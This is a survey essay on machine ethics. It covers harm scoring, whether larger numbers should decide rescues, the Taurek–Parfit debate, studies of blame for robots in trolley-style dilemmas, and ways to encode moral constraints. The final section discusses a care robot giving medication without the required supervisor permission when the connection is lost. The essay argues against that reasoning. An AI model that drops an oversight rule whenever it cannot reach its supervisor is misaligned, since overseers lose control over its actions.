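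Anderson and colleagues argue that a machine could follow act utilitarianism at least as well as a person with the same data, because it would do the arithmetic exactly, be impartial and consider every possible action. Jeremy only partly shows this, because a person still has to think of the actions, list everyone they affect and estimate the effects. The Andersons came to reject act utilitarianism as a complete theory because it can permit violations of individual rights.

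They kept part of the calculation in MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers when a patient refuses treatment. It rates how far each action satisfies or violates a duty, such as avoiding harm, on a scale from 2 to −2. In their general method, this rating combines the intensity and duration of an effect with the number of people affected. The scale limits how much the number of people can change the rating. If severe harm to three people already rates −2, severe harm to 300 can't rate lower.

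*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes MedEthEx as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum of duties. However, Anderson and colleagues wrote that simple weights could not capture how the duties relate to one another. Their program instead learns a logical rule for when one action is preferable to another. Dyoub and colleagues also describe a system closer to Jeremy. This system gives a weight to each good or bad effect of an action on a group of people, then subtracts the bad total from the good one.

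### Several moral theories on the same options

Jeremy has one moral theory built in. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) describes a system that takes the theory as an input, so a designer can apply several theories to the same options. The designer lists the values at stake, which can include lives, duties or consequences, and sorts them into layers. The designer then records whether each action promotes a value (+1), demotes it (−1) or doesn't affect it (0). In one version, the system adds up each action's numbers in the top layer and uses the next layer only to break a tie.

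In Badea's example, a diabetic called Hal urgently needs insulin to survive. He could take some, without her knowledge, from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. Taking it promotes Hal's life, but demotes Carla's life and her property rights. Leaving it has the opposite effects.

A selfish Hal puts only his own life in the top layer, so the system prefers taking the insulin. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives there, so each action scores +1 for one life and −1 for the other, for a total of 0. Property, in the layer below, breaks the tie, and he leaves the insulin.

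The same system can reproduce three different choices at the gate:

- If the designer gives every harm a −1 and puts them all in one layer, option X scores −1 and option Y scores −k. This is the head-count rule.
- If the designer uses −10 for a fall and −4 for a bump, which Badea's scheme allows as an extension, the result is the total-harm rule.
- If protection from falls goes in a higher layer than protection from bumps, the robot closes the gate for any number of bystanders, as it would under the worst-off rule.

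Badea suggests that people could also use the system to find which moral theories lead to the outcomes they want in a dilemma. This could show designers what their preferred choice commits them to. But they could also easily choose the answer first and then cite whichever theory supports it.

### What the scores measure

None of these systems settles what a harm score should measure. In *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) ask whether a care robot should count only years of life or also economic, psychological and social wellbeing. Different designers might want it to maximise happiness, pleasure or the satisfaction of people's preferences. A bad measure can make an injury look like an improvement. Pirni and colleagues imagine a robot that damages people's brains so that they feel less pain.

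A score also needs a zero point, which marks where harm begins. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use a default, which is a level of welfare that a person can reasonably expect. If an action causes someone to end up at welfare u when an alternative would have given them u′, and the default is d, the harm is:

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

The harm to a person is how far their outcome falls below the lower of two levels, the default and what the alternative would have given them. If their outcome is above that lower level, the harm is zero.

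Changing the default can reverse a decision. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable at a welfare of 0.5, while surgery has a 90% chance of a full cure, worth 1, and a 10% chance of death, worth 0. If the default is full health, the medicine causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.1, so surgery is better. Beckers and colleagues argue that 0.5 may be a more reasonable default for a patient who has got used to the medicine. The medicine then causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.05, so the patient should stay on the medicine.

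Another possible zero point is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. By that standard, letting the walker fall harms nobody, since she was going to fall anyway, but closing the gate harms every bystander, so a robot that minimises harm would never close it. Beckers and colleagues object to the same feature in a definition of harm by Richens, Beard and Thompson, under which doctors who treated nobody would harm nobody.

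They compare the two definitions on a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so counting deaths doesn't distinguish them, yet doctors prefer the first because it doesn't kill anyone. According to Richens and colleagues, the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients, those it kills who would have recovered without it. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with all the alternatives, including the other treatment, and get 16% for the first and 20% for the second. Both definitions support the doctors' preference, but they disagree about the size of the difference, which would matter if a designer had to weigh it against something else.

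### Comparing one person's harm with another's

Adding up harms assumes that a 4 for one person is equal to a 4 for anyone else. Beckers and colleagues point out this assumption, which can easily be wrong. If one of two bystanders at the gate is frail, a bump might be a 7 for her instead of a 4. The total for closing the gate then rises from 8 to 11, so the total-harm rule lets the walker fall.

The exact values on the 4-and-10 scale also matter more in a sum than in the original example. *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015) describes the scale as running from completely safe to very dangerous. With only one person in danger, a fall just needs to score higher than a bump, so the robot would make the same choice whether a fall scored 5 or 500.

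When scores are added across people, the ratio between them matters too. If a bump scores 4 and a fall scores 10, one fall is as bad as two and a half bumps, so the total-harm rule switches its choice when there are three bystanders. If a bump scored 2, the rule would switch at six bystanders, and if it scored 6, at two. Winfield and colleagues offered the numbers only as an illustration, so a designer who wanted to add them up would need another reason to accept that ratio.

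The other rules require less comparison between people. Pareto comparison and pairwise majority need only each person's own ranking of the options. The head-count rule needs a shared threshold for what counts as harm. The worst-off rule requires knowing who is worse off, but not by how much. However, rules that make fewer comparisons can ignore how severe a harm is. In a majority vote at the gate, two people avoiding a bump outvote one person avoiding a fall, even if the fall would be fatal.

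Risk complicates the comparison further. Suppose one policy is certain to harm a particular person, and another gives each of 100 people a 1% chance of the same harm. Both policies harm one person on average. But Beckers and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people are especially troubled when all the risk falls on a single victim. The researchers consider replacing each probability p with a weighted probability w(p), which reflects how people respond to risks. If people treat a 1% risk as zero, the second policy has a weighted harm of 0 and looks better than the first, but if they treat it as 3%, its weighted harm is 3 and it looks worse. The weighting therefore explains the greater concern about single victims only if people underweight small risks.

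Beckers and colleagues also apply weighting to a driverless car that can travel at the speed limit or at 80% of it. The chance of a fatal crash per trip is one in a million at the limit and half that at the slower speed. In their example, the slower speed has lower expected harm, but most people prefer the faster one because they treat the risk as zero. Weighting the probabilities down to zero reproduces this preference. This suggests that weighting describes drivers well, but it is a weak reason to build weighting into their cars, because the faster speed would cause about five extra deaths over 10 million trips.

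The philosopher Alastair Norcross described another apparent circle, this one involving small risks. He claimed that most people think one early death is worse than 5 million moderate headaches. They also seem to think the headaches are worse than 5 million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people will accept the risk of driving to a shop for headache tablets. Yet if poisonous gas exposes 5 million people to the same risk, they think this is worse than the single death.

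Beckers and colleagues reply that the two risks feel different because people ignore the familiar danger of driving and exaggerate the danger of the gas. The weighted harms therefore differ, and there is no circle. This explains the judgements but doesn't justify them, because the expected number of deaths is five in both cases.

### Who gets a score

Anyone missing from the table has no effect on the ranking, whether Jeremy's user left them out or the robot's sensors missed them. At the gate, if the robot overlooks one of the three bystanders, the total falls from 12 to 8, so the robot bumps all three.

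A sum also doesn't depend on which people are harmed. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The first harms people at random and the second harms only members of a poor minority, but the totals are equal. The researchers propose a penalty for disproportionate harm to such groups, which adds a moral rule to the sum.

Designers must also decide whether to give everyone's harm the same weight. Pirni and colleagues imagine a fire in the home of a patient who has a care robot and is expecting guests. Suppose the guests have arrived, and the robot can reach either the patient in one room or two guests in another. If everyone is in equal danger and their harm has equal weight, the robot goes to the guests under the total-harm rule. If the patient's harm counts more than twice as much as a guest's, the robot goes to the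 patient. Pirni and colleagues think everyone's wellbeing should morally count, but warn that fewer people may want a care robot that protects the general interest. They suggest considering both the owner's interests and everyone else's, and acknowledge there is no single way to balance them.

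## Whether the larger number should decide

Suppose the robot beside the hole can block only one of two paths. One person is on the left path, five are on the right, and all six face the same fall. The robot would block the right path under the total-harm rule, the head-count rule or a pairwise majority. This should be the easiest case for the greater-number rule, because helping the most people also prevents the most harm. Most moral philosophers think there is a duty to help the five when everything else is equal, but some deny it. Otsuka (2006), in *Saving lives, moral theory, and the claims of individuals*, observes that sound theoretical support for this duty is surprisingly difficult to find.

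### One drug for six people

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, took his main case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. In this case, he has a supply of a drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin to give each person a 50% chance of living. He would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

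One of Taurek's arguments starts from what David may do. If David owned a drug that could save either him or five others, he could keep it without wronging anybody, because none of the five has a claim to it. Someone might tell him that five deaths are worse than one, but David could ask who they are worse for, since his own death is worse for him. If David may put his own life first, a friend who owns the drug may put David's life first too. A mere preference could not cancel a real duty to save five lives. So if the friend may save David, Taurek concludes, nobody has a duty to save the five just because there are more of them.

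Taurek also denies that separate people's losses add up. When five people die, nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's would be, just as many people's minor headaches don't give anyone a migraine. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would rescue the five in one room rather than the one in another, to keep as much value as possible. But he cares about a person's death because of what that person loses, and David stands to lose as much as anyone.

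The argument about friendship has little bearing on a pavement robot, because it has no friends, but the argument about adding losses applies directly, since a robot that follows the total-harm rule adds up losses in the way Taurek rejects.

### Parfit's defence of counting

Parfit (1978) agrees in *Innumerate Ethics* that David may save himself but denies that this permission extends to other people. He thinks the permission is agent-relative, meaning that each person may give priority to their own life. A friend may have a similar permission, because losing someone we love is also terrible. Neither permission covers a stranger who loses nothing either way.

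Parfit uses a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm to show what follows if a person's permission to put himself first passes to others. Many people think the second stranger may keep his own arm instead of saving the first one's life. On Taurek's view, a bystander who could save either without any loss to himself would then also be free to save the arm. Taurek accepts this, but Parfit could think of nobody else who would.

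Parfit also points out that people already add up pains within a single life. Someone might reasonably think that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine, even though they would never feel all fifty at once. Fifty people with one headache each suffer about as much in total, although nobody feels all of it. This is a good answer to the claim that such a sum makes no sense, but a weaker answer to the claim that the sum shouldn't decide what happens to people. Someone who chooses a migraine to avoid fifty headaches benefits from the trade, but David gets nothing from the survival of the five.

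Parfit sees some value in a coin toss, because it gives everyone a chance. If a rescuer can save only one of two strangers, a toss has no downside. If the choice is between saving one person's life and another's arm, a toss gives the second person a chance, but Parfit thinks the risk to the first person's life outweighs this. He applies the same reasoning to the choice between saving David and saving five others, and he denies that saving the five gives David less than equal weight: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

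Taurek and Parfit therefore both appeal to equality, but Taurek wants everyone to have an equal chance, while Parfit wants everyone to have equal weight in the decision. In 1,000 emergencies like this one, a rescuer who always saved the five would let 1,000 people die, whereas one who tossed a coin to give everyone an equal chance would let about 3,000 die. Taurek would not accept this comparison as an objection, because it relies on adding up the deaths.

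### Whether one more person can break a tie

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have tried to justify saving the larger number without adding up anyone's losses. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, explains their argument with three people who need medicine:

1. Only Alan is in danger, so the rescuer must save him.
2. Alan and Bob are both in danger, and the rescuer can save only one. The rescuer may now save either, so Bob's presence has made a difference.
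3. Christine joins Bob, and the rescuer can save both of them or Alan. If the rescuer may still choose either side, Christine can complain that the decision is the same as it would have been without her. Bob's claim already balances Alan's, so hers should break the tie.

Doggett replies that Christine does make a difference even if the rescuer may choose either side, because he may now save her and must do so if he saves Bob. Doggett adds that Kamm and Scanlon's own view is open to the same complaint. On their view, the rescuer already has to save Bob and Christine, so adding a fourth person, Diane, to that side doesn't change where he goes. Kamm and Scanlon need the stronger claim that Christine's presence counts in favour of her side, which Taurek denies.

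Otsuka raised a different objection in 2000, arguing that the tie-break brings aggregation back in. Christine's claim is no stronger than Alan's, so it can't defeat his on its own. It changes the decision only if the rescuer weighs it together with Bob's claim against Alan's. Scanlon himself later remarked that he had been "under no illusion" that he had solved the problem (quoted in Zhang 2024, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*).

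When everyone faces the same harm, a program that cancels claims in pairs and chooses the side with somebody left over would always make the same choice as a program that counts the people on each side. The difference between the two methods therefore matters more for the justification than for the software.

The philosopher Jens Timmermann has defended a weighted lottery as another way to take account of Christine. For example, the rescuer could give Alan a 1 in 3 chance and the pair a 2 in 3 chance. Scanlon objects that the rescuer has already considered everyone's claim by this point, so has no reason to leave the result to luck. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, also looks for a middle position, in which numbers matter but a rescuer doesn't always have to save the larger group.

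### What happens without any adding

Otsuka (2004), in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, argues that people who refuse to add up claims can end up unable to choose. He imagines someone with three pills and four people paralysed in all their limbs. Each of the first three people would regain both arms from one pill and nothing more from extra pills. The fourth would regain one limb per pill. The table shows how many limbs each person would regain.

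| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one pill each to persons 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| B: one pill each to persons 1, 2 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| C: one pill to person 1, two to person 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| D: all three pills to person 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the person with the pills compares claims only one against one and gives priority to whoever would gain more. A is better than B, because the pill that changes hands restores two of person 3's limbs instead of one of person 4's. For the same reason, B is better than C, and C is better than D. But D is better than A, because person 4 would gain three limbs and nobody else would gain more than two. The ranking goes in a circle, like the majority vote with three options. Ranking the options by the total number of limbs restored removes the circle and puts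 A first.

Taurek could avoid this argument by refusing to make even these one-against-one comparisons, and he comes close to doing so when he allows a bystander to save an arm instead of a life. Otsuka thinks this refusal is harder to accept than the claim that numbers don't count. The argument is still disputed. *Don't Count on Taurek* rejects Otsuka's version of it but develops a similar one, and concludes that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices.

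### Small harms to many people

Adding up people's interests without limit also has consequences that many people reject. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines that equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on a man called Jones and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, his rescuers would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If they waited an hour for the match to end, his injuries would get no worse, but the shocks would continue. Scanlon thinks they should free Jones immediately, however many people are watching.

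Under the total-harm rule, whether a robot leaves Jones there depends on how many people are watching the match. If leaving him has a harm score of 1,000 and interrupting the match has a score of 0.001 per viewer, the robot would leave him once the audience passed 1 million.

Limited aggregation is meant to avoid this result while still letting numbers count when the harms are comparable. Parfit had already suggested a similar view, in which someone could choose to prevent one great harm rather than any number of much smaller ones, and still help a million people rather than one when the harms were equal.

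Alex Voorhoeve developed a detailed version in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The rescuer adds up the relevant claims and chooses the option with the largest total.

Voorhoeve decides which smaller claims can be added together against a larger one by asking whether someone could permissibly put their own smaller claim ahead of a stranger's larger one. A viewer couldn't justify leaving Jones in agony to see the match, so the viewers' claims don't count. If someone may keep their own arm instead of saving a stranger's life, then saving enough arms can outweigh saving a life. Taurek used the same permission to argue instead that a bystander need not save the life.

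In the gate case, the result depends on the threshold the designer sets for relevant harms. On the earlier scale, a bump is 40% as bad as a fall. If a harm is relevant when it is at least 25% as bad as the worst one, bumps are relevant, and three bystanders are enough to keep the gate open, as under the total-harm rule. If the threshold is 50%, bumps are irrelevant, and the robot closes the gate for any number of bystanders.

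The main difficulty is that an option nobody would choose can still affect the choice between two others. In this example, a harm counts only if it is at least 25% as bad as the worst one.

| Option | Who it saves | Score for each person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 person from death | 100 | 100 |
| B | 10 people from losing a leg | 30 | 300 |
| C | 100 people from a broken finger | 8 | 800 |

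If only A and B are available, legs are relevant and B wins. If only B and C are available, fingers are relevant and C wins. If only A and C are available, fingers are too minor to count against a death, so A wins. These comparisons form another circle.

When all three options are available, Voorhoeve's rule still selects B, because the fingers don't count when they compete with a death. But if someone else rescues the person in danger of dying, option A disappears, and under the rule the robot should switch from B to C. Critics object that removing an option the robot wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change its choice. Voorhoeve replies that a claim's weight can reasonably depend on what else is at stake.

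That reply may be acceptable as moral philosophy, but it creates an engineering problem. A robot's software has to shorten its list of options before it compares them, as the NAO robots did by keeping at most five. Dropping a losing option can change which option wins under limited aggregation, but not under the total-harm rule.

### The argument from prior chances

Taurek discusses a case that seems to count against his view. A volcano is erupting on an island, with many people at the north end and a few at the south. A Coast Guard captain is halfway between them with the only rescue ship. Taurek admits that tossing a coin would seem absurd, and that the captain may well have a duty to go north. He explains this without claiming that more deaths are worse. The ship belongs to everybody, and they could all have agreed in advance that it should save as many people as possible, because this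 would give each person the best chance of rescue.

In the drug case, suppose each of the six people is equally likely to be in any of the six positions. Saving the five gives everyone a 5 in 6 chance of survival, or about 83%, while a coin toss gives everyone 50%. All six therefore have a selfish reason to prefer saving the five. The same reasoning applied to the three people who took turns at the gate, who all did better under a fixed policy of closing it.

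The positions don't have to be exactly equal. If a person has probability p of being the one alone, their chance of survival is 1 − p when the rescuer saves the five and 1/2 when the rescuer tosses a coin. The larger-number policy is better for them when p is below 1/2, but its advantage shrinks as p rises, and above 1/2 the coin is better.

Suppose one person lives in the south and is alone in 90% of emergencies, while each of the other five is alone in 2% of them. A weighted lottery saves the group of five with probability 5/6. The table shows each person's chance of survival.

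| Policy | All positions equally likely | Southerner | Each northerner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 83% | 10% | 98% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Weighted lottery | 72% | 23% | 82% |

Taurek makes the same point about the island. If most people live in the north, southerners who pay an equal share for the ship get less protection for their money. He thinks they could fairly demand a different policy, a lower payment or some other compensation. Parfit agrees that equal payments would be unfair, but he proposes that the five pay David's share. This keeps the policy that saves the most lives, although David benefits little from the payment if he dies.

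The argument suits robots better than it suits a person who owns a drug, because a robot's designer chooses a policy before anyone knows who will be in danger. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller use similar reasoning in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), arguing that a shared setting that minimises harm would be in people's own interest, even though a car might sometimes sacrifice its passenger.

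The argument could support using the rule in a pavement robot if most pedestrians were sometimes alone and sometimes in a group. It would be weaker for a night worker who always walks home alone past groups leaving a bar. The designer could look for such people in records of who uses the street, and might place another robot on the worker's route instead of changing the rule.

### What people expect of robots

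Psychologists have also studied whether people want robots to favour the larger number. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle, Scheutz and two colleagues (2016), describes three online experiments about a runaway train in a coal mine. Four miners on the train will die unless somebody switches it to a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Participants read that a repairman, a robot or an AI without a robot body had either switched the train or left it alone, then rated how much blame the agent deserved. Drawings showed the robot as either mechanical or humanlike.

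The first experiment had 633 participants. When the wording was neutral, they gave the repairman an average blame score of 47.9 for switching the train and 27.8 for leaving it alone. They blamed the mechanical robot less for switching the train (24.0) than for leaving it alone (31.4). Participants judged the humanlike robot and the AI much as they judged the repairman. The difference between the repairman and the mechanical robot disappeared when the wording drew attention to the single miner.

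The second experiment, with 941 participants, failed to replicate this result. Participants blamed every kind of agent more for switching the train than for doing nothing. In the third, with 423 participants, the agent could instead drop a cart onto the track to slow the train. People who saw pictures blamed the repairman much more for acting than for doing nothing, and blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for doing nothing. However, the difference between these two patterns was not statistically significant (p = .08).

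The evidence that appearance matters is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The two robots had identical descriptions, so the best test is to compare them directly. In the first experiment, that comparison gave p = .11, so a difference this large would appear fairly often by chance. Malle and Scheutz acknowledge that the overall effect is small and may not always replicate.

*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) used the same story but made the robot an adviser. The repairman asks either a robot or a human assistant whether he should switch the train. The researchers recruited 555 people and randomly assigned each to one of the two assistants and one of two recommendations. They excluded many participants, including the 38.9% of the robot group who didn't consider a robot a meaningful target of blame, which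 left 71 to 77 people in each of the four conditions.

| Adviser and advice | Average blame, from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Human, switch the train | 3.3 |
| Human, leave it alone | 3.4 |
| Robot, switch the train | 4.2 |
| Robot, leave it alone | 5.3 |

Participants blamed robots more than humans overall. The results were inconclusive on whether the advice affected blame differently for robots and humans. There was much stronger evidence that participants trusted both robot and human advisers more when they recommended saving the four. Trust averaged 4.7 out of 7 for that advice, compared with 3.9 for the opposite advice. So this study gives little support to the idea that people want robots to follow a different principle from humans.

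Starr and colleagues suggest that people expect both humans and robots to favour the common good, but forgive a human who can't bring himself to sacrifice somebody. They report that earlier studies, including one in Japan, found that people blamed robots more than humans for doing nothing. In the 2016 experiments, blame for robots and humans differed more when they acted than when they did nothing, so the results don't show a stable pattern that a designer could copy.

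A stable pattern would show only what people are willing to accept from a robot, not whether saving the larger number is right. Even if most participants agreed with Parfit, that would not refute Taurek. Starr and colleagues caution that the advice people like best may not be the most ethical. Acceptance still matters to designers, because people may refuse to use a robot whose choices they condemn.

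The coal mine case also mixes two questions, because the agent can save the four only by causing another person's death. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, on a choice between two rescues. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. The researchers found the same pattern in a web survey of about 19,000 people. A robot that recorded only the predicted injuries could not follow that preference, because it would have no record of who was to blame.

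## How moral rules limit the choice

In another of Philippa Foot's cases, someone could kill one person and use the organs to save five others. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that small changes to such stories greatly change people's judgements. A robot surgeon that followed a bare greater-number rule would kill the one person, because if each death scores 10, killing that person totals 10 and letting the five die totals 50. The head-count rule and pairwise majority also favour the killing. Under the worst-off rule, the two options are equal, because somebody dies either way.

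Dyoub and colleagues describe a system by Selmer Bringsjord's group in which software agents look after two hospital patients. The agents could end one patient's life support to secure organs for five people, and could delay the other's very costly pain medication to save hospital resources. The group wrote several codes of ethics in formal logic. The agents take both actions under the harshest utilitarian code and neither under the most benevolent code.

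A designer who wants a robot to save the larger number of people, but not by killing someone for their organs, has to add a constraint. Designers can do this in several ways, which can lead to different choices even when they start from the same moral rule.

### Removing forbidden options

The simplest constraint is a veto, which removes forbidden options before the greater-number rule compares the rest. In the organ case, it removes the option of killing, and would do so even if the organs could save 5 million people.

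Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, shows how a veto can still fail after designers try to repair it. A robot might do nothing whenever its usual action is forbidden. But doing nothing can also be wrong, as in the example of the hole, so the designer adds inaction to the list of forbidden actions and tells the robot to take the best action that remains. Eventually, the robot meets a situation where every option is forbidden.

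Scheutz describes a self-driving car that could face this problem. A boy runs into the street after his ball, and the car can't brake in time. It can avoid him only by crashing into an occupied parked car. If the list forbids both collisions, the software has no permitted option. The car then keeps going and hits the boy, although no part of the program selected that outcome.

The designer could tell the robot to pick the option with the highest utility when every option is forbidden. Scheutz objects that the robot's utilities may not reflect how serious each violation is. Harm scores would partly meet this objection, because they measure what happens to people. He also objects that some rights should hold regardless of utility, and harm scores don't address that objection.

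In the system that Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) describe in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, each moral principle returns the options it permits, and the robot may choose only options that all the applicable top-ranked principles permit. If the robot must always act and never break a rule, the designer has to make sure that at least one such option always exists. This is feasible for a robot with three rules and four actions, but much harder for one on a public street.

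The paper also mentions a looser version, in which the robot may take any option that at least one top-ranked principle permits. The car could then hit either person, and a greater-number rule could decide between them. But this version weakens every ban. If a duty to save lives had the same rank as the ban on killing, the robot surgeon could take the organs.

A veto also needs a threshold for risk. Almost any action has some chance of killing someone, so a ban on every risk of death would rule out almost everything. If the ban covers only risks above 1%, the robot can take a 0.9% risk any number of times. After 100 independent risks of that size, the chance of at least one death is about 60%.

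### Putting the rules in order

A designer can instead put the moral rules in strict order of priority. The robot can still choose when every option breaks a rule, because some violations rank as less serious than others.

Dennis and Fisher describe a program of this kind for an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its rules, in order of priority, are to avoid harming people, harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The aircraft lands in an empty field if it can. If it can't, it chooses an empty road, where it might damage infrastructure, over a field with people in it.

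The ranking does not depend on how large each harm is, so a trivial gain on a higher-ranked consideration outweighs any loss on a lower-ranked one. Suppose the aircraft has to choose between a field where it would slightly injure a sheep and one where it would destroy the power lines that supply a town. Harming animals ranks as worse than damaging property, so the aircraft destroys the power lines.

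The same thing happens when the top-ranked consideration is a measured quantity. In another program that Dennis and Fisher describe, a robot ranks its tasks by Asimov's laws. A task ranks higher under the first law if it keeps a human further from danger, so the robot would wreck itself to keep that person 3.00 metres from a hazard instead of 2.99.

An obvious fix is to treat small differences as ties. In this example, the robot ignores distance differences under half a metre.

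| Path | Person's distance from the hazard | Damage to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 m | 10 |
| B | 2.6 m | 5 |
| C | 2.2 m | 0 |

B beats A because their distances count as equal and B does less damage. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because it keeps the person 0.8 metres further away. The repair has produced another circle, like the one in the majority vote with three options. The designer could avoid this by sorting distances into fixed bands, such as above and below 2.5 metres, but then a one-centimetre difference at the boundary would again decide the choice.

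Giving one rule strict priority over the others works best when every violation of that rule is serious. "Do not kill" is a better candidate than "do not touch anyone without permission", which would stop a robot from brushing past one person to save a hundred.

### Putting a price on a violation

A designer can also treat breaking a moral rule as an extra harm and add it to the total. Suppose each death scores 10 and using a person as a means scores 20. Killing one person for organs then scores 10 + 20 = 30, and letting n patients die scores 10n.

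| Patients who need organs | Score for killing one person | Score for letting the patients die | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 20 | Let them die |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | Tie |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | Kill |
| 5 | 30 | 50 | Kill |

The robot kills when 10n is greater than 30, so it breaks the ban on killing when doing so would save at least four people. A penalty of 30 therefore wouldn't protect the one person in Foot's case.

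A higher penalty raises the limit. With a penalty of P, the robot kills when n is greater than 1 + P/10, so a ban that holds for up to a million patients needs a penalty of nearly 10 million. But a penalty that large can distort decisions about small risks. A one-in-a-million chance of using somebody as a means would add almost 10 to the expected harm, about as much as a certain death. The robot might let one person die to avoid a tiny risk of breaking the rule, which is also a problem with strict priority.

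Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, raise a more basic objection to the Andersons' numerical duties. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an unjustly accused manager to prison, because this would satisfy the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 people each gain 1, the violation of her autonomy has to score −10,001 to rule out the false testimony. If there is only one stockholder, −2 is enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the wrong done to the manager should depend on how many people would profit from it.

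A designer could reply that the penalty should be −10,001 in every case, so that the ban gives way only when more than 10,001 people stand to gain. Some philosophers accept such limits for killing, because they think a ban may have to yield when enough lives are at stake. It is much harder to accept that gains to enough stockholders could justify framing the manager. A single penalty can't distinguish these cases unless the designer also limits which benefits count, as in limited aggregation.

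The robot also has to weigh moral penalties against practical concerns such as energy use. In one of Scheutz's examples, a robot can carry a severely wounded person to hospital or call for help and wait. If carrying the person uses a lot of energy, the robot may decide to wait. Scheutz thinks no amount of energy use should make it wait, but the robot still needs to save energy when nobody is in danger.

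### Recharging or reviving a patient

Baum and colleagues argue that designers need explicit constraints because adjusting the rewards isn't enough. In their example, an imaginary hospital robot serves up to three patients in separate rooms, and each trip drains its battery. The patients' requests range from fetching water to reviving someone. In the key case, a patient needs reviving now. The robot has enough energy to do it but not to return to the charging station afterwards, and it predicts other emergencies later.

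Suppose two other patients each have an 80% chance of needing the robot later, and a charged robot would save anyone who did. If saving a life is worth r, reviving the present patient is worth r and recharging is worth 1.6r. Making r larger doesn't make reviving the better option, because both values grow in proportion. The designer could give a bigger reward for emergencies happening now, but that would amount to adding a rule that favors present patients.

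Baum and colleagues say that at least some ethicists would want the robot to help the present patient. They add that even those who disagree shouldn't build a robot that recharges in this situation, because people who saw it turn away from a dying patient wouldn't trust it.

That second argument is weaker than it looks, because it relies on the consequences of losing trust, which a designer could in principle add to the rewards. And if each patient is equally likely to have the first emergency, a robot that recharges gives all of them a better chance of survival, by the same reasoning that favoured saving the five. The example does show that a designer who wants the robot to rescue whoever is in front of it has to specify this explicitly.

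The proposed filter limits the robot's options before the robot compares their utilities. If a request is high-priority, the filter permits only answering it. If a request is low-priority and the robot couldn't serve the patient and still get back to the charger, the filter permits only recharging. In all other cases, it permits both.

The filter requires information about how urgent a request is, but Baum and colleagues deliberately withhold this from the robot so that patients can't get faster service by exaggerating. Because the robot has only probabilities, they propose that it weigh each argument by how likely the situation is and how important the relevant principle is.

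For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the patient needs reviving and a 90% chance that the patient wants water. Suppose also that the principle about emergencies has an importance of 50 and the one about saving energy has an importance of 4. The argument for answering scores 0.1 × 50 = 5 and the argument for recharging scores 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the robot answers. The record of these arguments also shows why the robot chose to answer.

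If the importance of each principle is a finite number, the method is another system of penalties, in which enough minor reasons can outweigh a major one. If the designer makes the emergency principle infinitely important, the robot must answer whenever there is any chance of an emergency, and it may drain its battery while fetching water.

### Overriding a ban

Sometimes a robot should break a rule that is usually sound. *Think and Do the Right Thing*, by Scheutz and Malle, describes a care robot in the home of a largely immobile patient. The robot must keep the patient's pain as low as possible and get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows the drug would be harmless, but it can't reach the supervisor because the wireless connection is down.

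They express the problem in deontic logic, a formal language for duties and permissions. Here, O means "it is obligatory that", and G means "the robot gives the medication".

1. If the robot has no permission, then O(not G).
2. If the patient is in pain, then O(G).
3. The robot has no permission.
4. The patient is in pain.
5. From 1 and 3, O(not G).
6. From 2 and 4, O(G).
7. The robot can't both give the medication and not give it.

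Lines 5 and 6 give the robot two duties that it can't fulfil together. This isn't a logical contradiction, but it becomes one if the designer adds the principle, associated with Kant, that "ought implies can".

Scheutz and Malle suggest that the robot could use this principle to justify giving the medication. If it can't get permission, it has no duty to get it, and they say it can then also drop the ban on giving medication without permission. The second step doesn't follow, because the robot can still obey the ban by withholding the medication. If a lost connection lifted the ban, a patient could get any drug by unplugging the router.

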